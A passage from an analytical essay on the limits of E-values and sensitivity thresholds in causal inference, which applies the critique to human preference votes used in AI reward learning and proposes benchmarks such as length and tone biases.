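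Authors who try to make a comparison can still make errors. *Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) reports an E-value of 1.96 and says that this exceeds the confounding strength of every measured covariate, which is at most 0.108. But the 0.108 is a share of explained variance, which can't exceed 1, and an E-value can't be below 1, so the comparison would have come out the same way for any result. The paper also gives an E-value of 2.18 for the confidence interval, although shifting the interval's nearer limit to 1 can't take more confounding than shifting the estimate to 1.

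None of these papers tests what readers understand. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) comes closest to such a test, but its readers were language models. Four models were given the effect sizes and the list of measured confounders for 11 published E-values from four studies. Three models calculated every E-value correctly without being given the formula, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. The models then rated confounding as "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely" to explain each result, and all four agreed on only five of the 11.

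The models also disagreed with the original authors. A study of smoking and lung disease concluded that confounding was not a very plausible explanation for any of its three results, including one with an E-value of 1.83. All four models answered "possibly" for that one. Xiang and colleagues treat the published conclusions as the correct answers, but Blum and colleagues' findings suggest that the models may sometimes have judged better. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their mistakes may not resemble those of a doctor or a policymaker. Still, the test separates calculation from interpretation, and even models that calculated accurately disagreed on interpretation.

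### Does the E-value add anything?

Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, objected that the E-value contains no new information because it is almost a linear function of the estimate. VanderWeele, Mathur and Ding (2019) replied in the same journal with *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value*, and Greenland, Kaufman and others later criticised the E-value further. According to Sjölander and Greenland, the critics agree that a number calculated without any information about confounders can mislead people about confounding.

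VanderWeele and colleagues accept that the E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio, but so, they point out, is a p-value often computable from an estimate and its confidence interval. They argue that reporting the E-value is still useful because few people can do the conversion in their heads. In their example, two studies both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals that start at 1.04 and 1.12. The E-values for the intervals are 1.24 and 1.49, and confounders as strong as 1.49 are rarer, but most readers would treat the two studies as similar if they saw only the intervals.

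That defence seems right but incomplete, and it applies equally to the developer's thresholds. They are useful only because the developer can compare them with something, such as a measured effect of length. Reporting the number without a comparison only restates the result.

A second dispute concerns many weak confounders acting together. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that dozens of modest confounders could add up to a very strong one, so a high E-value may give false reassurance. Greenland argues instead that a low E-value may cause needless alarm, because adjusting for strong factors such as age and sex already removes much of the confounding from unmeasured ones. MacLehose and colleagues go further and call E-values for unsuspected confounders an exercise in "unwarranted paranoia", since epidemiologists have rarely had to abandon a plausible association because of such a confounder.

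Sjölander and Greenland show that both complaints can be true of the same data. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, which included 14 possible confounders, to study whether patients who had taken certain painkillers were more likely to receive a psychiatric diagnosis. They assumed that adjusting for all 14 gave the true risk ratio, 1.15, then pretended that some were missing.

When the analysis adjusted for none of the 14 factors, the risk ratio was 1.24, a bias of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the two confounding strengths that Ding and VanderWeele's bound requires were 9.93 and 261. The second compares the riskiest combination of the 14 factors with the safest, however few patients have either. Confounding that strong could in theory divide the risk ratio by 9.6, so the bound allowed a true ratio as low as 0.13. After adjustment for the five most influential factors,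 the remaining bias was below 1%, but the bound still allowed a ratio as low as 0.70. The bound rose above 1 only once the analysis adjusted for 11 of the factors.

An analyst who guessed the two strengths correctly would therefore have dismissed a real association, and one who considered 1.79 large would have been right by luck. VanderWeele and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They suggest grouping the missing confounders into a few broad categories, which they say is enough to get within about 3% of the true effect because pooling the extremes with more typical cases brings them closer together. They also say that researchers missing several strong confounders should look for better data. Sjölander and Greenland reply that hardly anyone could guess the strength of an imaginary grouping of unmeasured variables, and that most studies lack several confounders. They think the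 E-value is useful mainly when researchers are worried about one known factor.

The same issue arises with preference data. Suppose four features, such as length, tone, formatting and screen position, each multiply the odds of winning by 1.28. If all four favour A, they multiply its odds by 2.7, enough to turn an even split into the developer's 70%. If the features are unrelated and each is equally likely to favour either answer, all four favour A in only one pair in 16, and their effects largely cancel across many pairs. Unlike the epidemiologist, the developer can look at A and B and count which features favour A.

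### More bias, more apparent robustness

*Assessment of the E-value in the presence of bias amplification* (2024) tested the E-value on simulated patients. The true effect of treatment was a risk ratio of 1.07, and hidden factors influenced both who got the treatment and who recovered. The researchers created 1,000 datasets of 10,000 patients for each of ten levels of correlation between the measured and hidden factors, then analysed them with several standard methods. The more a method overstated the effect, the larger the E-value was.

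This follows from the formula. A risk ratio of 1.07 has an E-value of 1.34, and if confounding inflates the ratio to 1.20, the E-value rises to 1.69. A larger ratio does take more confounding to explain away, so the formula is correct. But a reader who treats a high E-value as a sign that the study is free of confounding will be more reassured the more confounding inflates the ratio.

Thresholds for preferences have the same weakness. If a bias toward length raises A's share of the votes from 70% to 80%, the odds multiplier needed to overturn the result rises from 2.33 to 4.0. The bias that the developer's conclusion is supposed to withstand therefore makes the conclusion look more robust.

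Costa proposes replacing the threshold with the probability that confounding exceeds it. This would address the question readers care about and make it harder to report a number without thinking about actual confounders. But the analyst would have to state in advance how strong confounding is likely to be, and two analysts with different expectations would get different probabilities from the same data.

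### Benchmarking against measured variables

Most advice on interpreting these numbers is about benchmarking. VanderWeele and Mathur recommend that authors report E-values for both the estimate and the confidence interval, discuss which confounders might be missing, and compare the E-value with the effects of measured covariates or with earlier studies that measured the missing variable. *An approach to quantifying the potential importance of residual confounding* (2021) sets out a similar procedure for reviewers of whole bodies of evidence. They calculate the E-value, choose a well-studied reference confounder, work out how much it could change the result, and then judge whether the remaining confounding could matter.

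In a meta-analysis by Gaster and colleagues, for example, women who took antidepressants in early pregnancy were 1.41 times as likely to miscarry, which gives an E-value of 2.17. Smoking is 2.06 times as common among women who take antidepressants, so it would have to multiply the risk of miscarriage by 2.3 to explain the result. It is estimated to multiply the risk by only 1.32, so smoking alone does not explain the result. Drinking more than 35 units of alcohol a week is 10.25 times as common among women on antidepressants and multiplies the risk of miscarriage by 3.1. Both figures exceed 2.17, and Gaster and colleagues conclude that heavy drinking could explain the association.

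That conclusion doesn't hold once we account for the share of women who drank heavily. By Cornfield's equation, drinking could produce a ratio of 1.41 only if about 2.2% of the women who did not take antidepressants drank this much, and therefore about 23% of those who took them. If the shares were 0.2% and 2%, drinking would produce a ratio of about 1.04. Gaster and colleagues warn that a rare confounder may not explain a result even if it passes the E-value test, but they don't apply the warning to their own example.

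Another benchmark is how much the measured variables have already changed the estimate. Andrade discusses a study of autism in children whose mothers took acetaminophen (paracetamol) during pregnancy. The hazard ratio was 1.26 before adjustment and 1.05 after it, and the adjusted ratio has an E-value of 1.28. Adjusting for measured confounders therefore reduced the hazard ratio by a factor of 1.20. Unmeasured confounding about a quarter as strong, on a logarithmic scale, would remove the remaining association. This comparison is easier to judge than an E-value of 1.28, but it assumes that the adjustments removed bias rather than adding it.

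Cinelli and Hazlett built benchmarking into their method. The analyst picks a measured variable and calculates how the estimate would change if a missing confounder were as strong as that variable, or two or three times as strong. In the Darfur survey they used the respondent's sex, a sensible choice because the attackers often targeted women. A confounder as strong as sex would explain about 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 0.9% of that in injury, and would reduce the estimated effect from 0.097 to 0.075. One three times as strong would reduce it to 0.030, so a confounder would have to be more than three times as strong as sex to eliminate the effect.

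They also warn against reading the benchmark directly from a regression table. A missing confounder distorts the estimated effects of the measured variables as well as the main result, so the benchmark can be wrong too. Their formulas correct for this. VanderWeele and Mathur add that a covariate's effect varies with the population and with the other variables the study adjusts for.

An analyst can't learn from the formulas whether the missing confounder resembles anything measured. In the vitamin C study, the missing factor was the stage of the cancer, which probably mattered more to survival than anything the researchers had matched on. If a study measures only trivial factors, its benchmarks will be weak, and its result will look strong next to them.

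### What could serve as a benchmark for irrationality

A developer needs figures for bias that can be compared with the threshold. Measured framing effects are the most direct source, because they show how far an irrelevant feature can move people's choices. The table converts several of the effects already described to the threshold's scale.

| Influence | Change in choices | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|
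| Default, COVID vaccination question | 30.3% to 34.2% decline | 1.2 |
| One unit of normalised length, Chatbot Arena | 50% to 56% of votes | 1.28 |
| Very positive tone rather than neutral, LMArena, unadjusted | 50% to 64% of votes | 1.8 |
| *Needed to turn an even split into the developer's 70%* | *50% to 70% of votes* | *2.33* |
| Default, retirement plan | 49.1% to 85.9% enrol | 6.3 |

Following Cinelli and Hazlett, the developer could say that a bias would have to be 3.4 times as strong as the effect of one unit of length to account for the result (0.85/0.249). But the two default effects are on opposite sides of the threshold, and they differ by far more than any reasonable margin of error, partly because enrolling in a pension takes paperwork and answering a survey doesn't. A benchmark from one task is therefore a poor guide to another. Both default effects also compare opposite defaults.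 If those defaults bias choices equally in opposite directions, the bias relative to a neutral question is the square root of the figure shown, about 1.1 for vaccination and 2.5 for the pension.

The chatbot figure for positive tone would be much smaller after adjustment. The figure for length is already adjusted, but if half of the effect reflects useful content, the bias is half as large and the developer's result is twice as robust to it.

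Disagreement between repeated answers is easier to measure, because the developer only has to ask the same people again. A slip rate like the 20% implied by the repeated votes in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is a good benchmark for random noise but a poor one for bias, because annotators who always vote for the longer answer would lower it. People who change their minds for good reasons would raise it, even though those changes aren't slips.

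When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement flipped on 18.6% of prompts. This figure is closer to what a developer needs because it measures how often conclusions fail and so needs no conversion. Breaking it down by the size of the original majority would make it more useful, since a 51 to 49 split can flip much more easily than a 70 to 30 split. The figure also doesn't capture any bias that consistent annotators share.

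A third candidate is the gap between hurried and careful judgements. The developer could have people rejudge a random sample of pairs, with more time and a requirement to check the facts, and measure how much the odds change. If they change by a factor of less than 1.5 for 95% of the pairs, a majority of more than 60% would probably remain a majority after careful judgement on similar pairs, and the developer could flag closer votes for review. Each pair would need many votes, because even with 400 hurried and 400 careful votes, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points.

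This is the same idea as Goldin and Reck's decision-quality instruments. The re-annotation exercise in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* shows that the idea is practical, but it produced no usable figure for the gap. But extra time doesn't correct a false belief that everyone holds, and a person who thinks for longer may just find better reasons for the answer they liked at first.

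For demonstrations, analysts could use published estimates of how people discount the future. In the earlier example with a reward ten steps away, the conclusion failed if the discount factor was below 0.933 per step. Whether a factor that low is plausible depends on how long a step is. If each step is a year, 0.933 is an annual discount rate of about 7%, and many people are less patient than that. If each step is a day, it is a discount rate of about 7% a day, which would be extraordinary for someone who discounts exponentially.

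But people who discount hyperbolically can be that impatient over short delays. Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $110 tomorrow has a discount factor of 0.909 for the first day. If the same factor applies every day, a reward in ten days is worth 39% of its face value, which overturns the conclusion. With a standard hyperbolic curve through the same point, 1/(1 + 0.1t), it is worth exactly 50%, the breakdown point. So whether an estimate from a one-day delay overturns the conclusion depends on the assumed shape of discounting. Estimates from choices about money also may not apply to a person driving a car or putting off a paper.

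### What a report on preferences could include

AI researchers already publish some of what a sensitivity analysis needs, such as Arena's confidence intervals and style adjustments. But no reward-learning paper or AI laboratory appears to report a breakdown point for an inferred preference alongside an estimate of how much bias is likely.

A developer with 1,000 votes could follow VanderWeele and Mathur's three recommendations, doing the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. The developer could report that a bias would have to multiply the odds of choosing A by 2.33 to account for the result, or by 2.0 to bring the lower end of the confidence interval to an even split. The developer would also name length as the main concern, give the lengths of both answers, and state that one unit of normalised length multiplied the odds by 1.28 on Chatbot Arena, which had different voters and questions.

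Experience with E-values suggests that researchers would adopt the first sentence of such a report much faster than the rest. A formula that produces a threshold from a vote share alone is easy to add to standard software, and most of the 87 papers reported little beyond the threshold. Developers can also choose the scale, so they could describe the same 70% by whichever number sounds better. A rule that fixed the scale in advance and required a measured benchmark beside every threshold would prevent both problems, but it would mean collecting some votes solely to measure bias.
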